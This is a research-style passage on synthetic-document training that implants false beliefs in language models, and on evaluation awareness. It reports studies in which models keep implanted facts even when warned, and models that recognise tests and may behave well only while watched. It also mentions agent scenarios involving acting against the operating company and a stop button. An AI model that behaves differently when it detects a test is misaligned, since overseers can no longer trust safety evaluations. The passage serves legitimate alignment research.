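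The training can also weaken a model's general ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this by asking models whether various names referred to something real or fictional, including fictional places such as Hogwarts and names the researchers had made up. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of this ability, while the model trained to take facts from its prompt kept most of it.

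The third difficulty is that a model that learns its developers implant false beliefs may start to doubt what they tell it, including true statements about safety. Developers could reduce the deception by telling the model that they implant false beliefs, without saying which beliefs are false. In current tests, describing the method to the model, either in training or in the prompt, didn't weaken the implanted beliefs. A more capable model might respond differently, since it could use the description to work out which of its beliefs to question.

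### When a model can tell that its training is artificial

*Believe It or Not* found that models often learn from documents even when they are obviously fake. Before training, the Llama model rated most of the synthetic documents as highly artificial, but it still adopted the false facts after training on them. It then rated documents about its own implanted fact as more realistic than it had before, and in some cases as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

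The researchers added an explicit warning to every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the warning listed which claims were wrong. When asked directly, the model interpreted these warnings correctly and described the documents as untrustworthy. Training on the documents still implanted the more plausible facts about as well as it had without the warnings, but it implanted the egregious facts less well.

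The researchers did prevent the model from adopting the facts by training it on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. Their explanation is that the model learned the facts as part of a role and dropped them when the role ended. The same instruction at the top of a document had a weaker effect.

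The model still learned when it recognized that a situation was artificial, but not when it treated the situation as a performance. This difference matters for any training in an altered world. Suppose developers train a language-model agent in a simulated factory where the stop button does nothing, and the prompt presents the factory as a game. The agent may learn to leave the button alone in the game but not carry the habit over to a real factory. This is only a possibility, because the experiment concerned facts rather than habits of action. Developers could test for it by removing the game description from the prompt and checking whether the agent still leaves the button alone.

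### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Recognition causes a different problem after training, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often recognize evaluations. How much this distorts a safety test depends on how often the model recognizes tests and how much its behavior then changes.

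For example, suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and does no harm in them, but causes harm in 5% of the runs that it takes for real use. Its measured rate of harm is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. If it recognizes all real use, the rate for its users will be 5%. Running more tests doesn't correct this underestimate. After 300 trials without harm, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of about 1%. But the model took only 60 of those trials for real use, so the correct bound is about 5%, and the developers usually don't know which 60 trials those were.

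The test could also overstate the danger, because a model that takes a scene for fiction may do something it would never do to real people.

Counting how often a model mentions that a scene looks staged gives only a rough measure of recognition. The model may notice without mentioning it, or mention it without acting any differently. To find out whether recognition affects behavior, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behavior changes. Hua and colleagues (2026), for instance, worked on steering test-aware models to act as if they were deployed.

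An implanted belief could in principle serve the same purpose by convincing the model that it isn't being tested. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tried this in scenarios where an AI agent could act against the company it works for. Putting the false fact in the specially trained part of the prompt didn't clearly work better than writing it in an ordinary prompt or editing the scenario. One reason was that the small models in the study often acted as if they believed such prompts anyway, so there was little disbelief to remove.

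For facts about the model's own situation, the researchers measured only whether behavior changed and did not claim that the model believed them. The model may only have gone along with the prompt. If an agent goes along with "nobody will press your stop button" in a test, its behavior there gives little assurance about what it will do around a real stop button.

These were all laboratory tests of research models, most of them much weaker than the best current systems, so they don't measure how often deployed models recognize tests or how differently those models behave with real users. Developers who have records of real use can measure that difference directly by rerunning the model on situations from the records and comparing how often it causes harm there and in their artificial tests. But a replayed conversation may contain signs that it isn't live, such as an old date or a tool that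 returns a canned answer.
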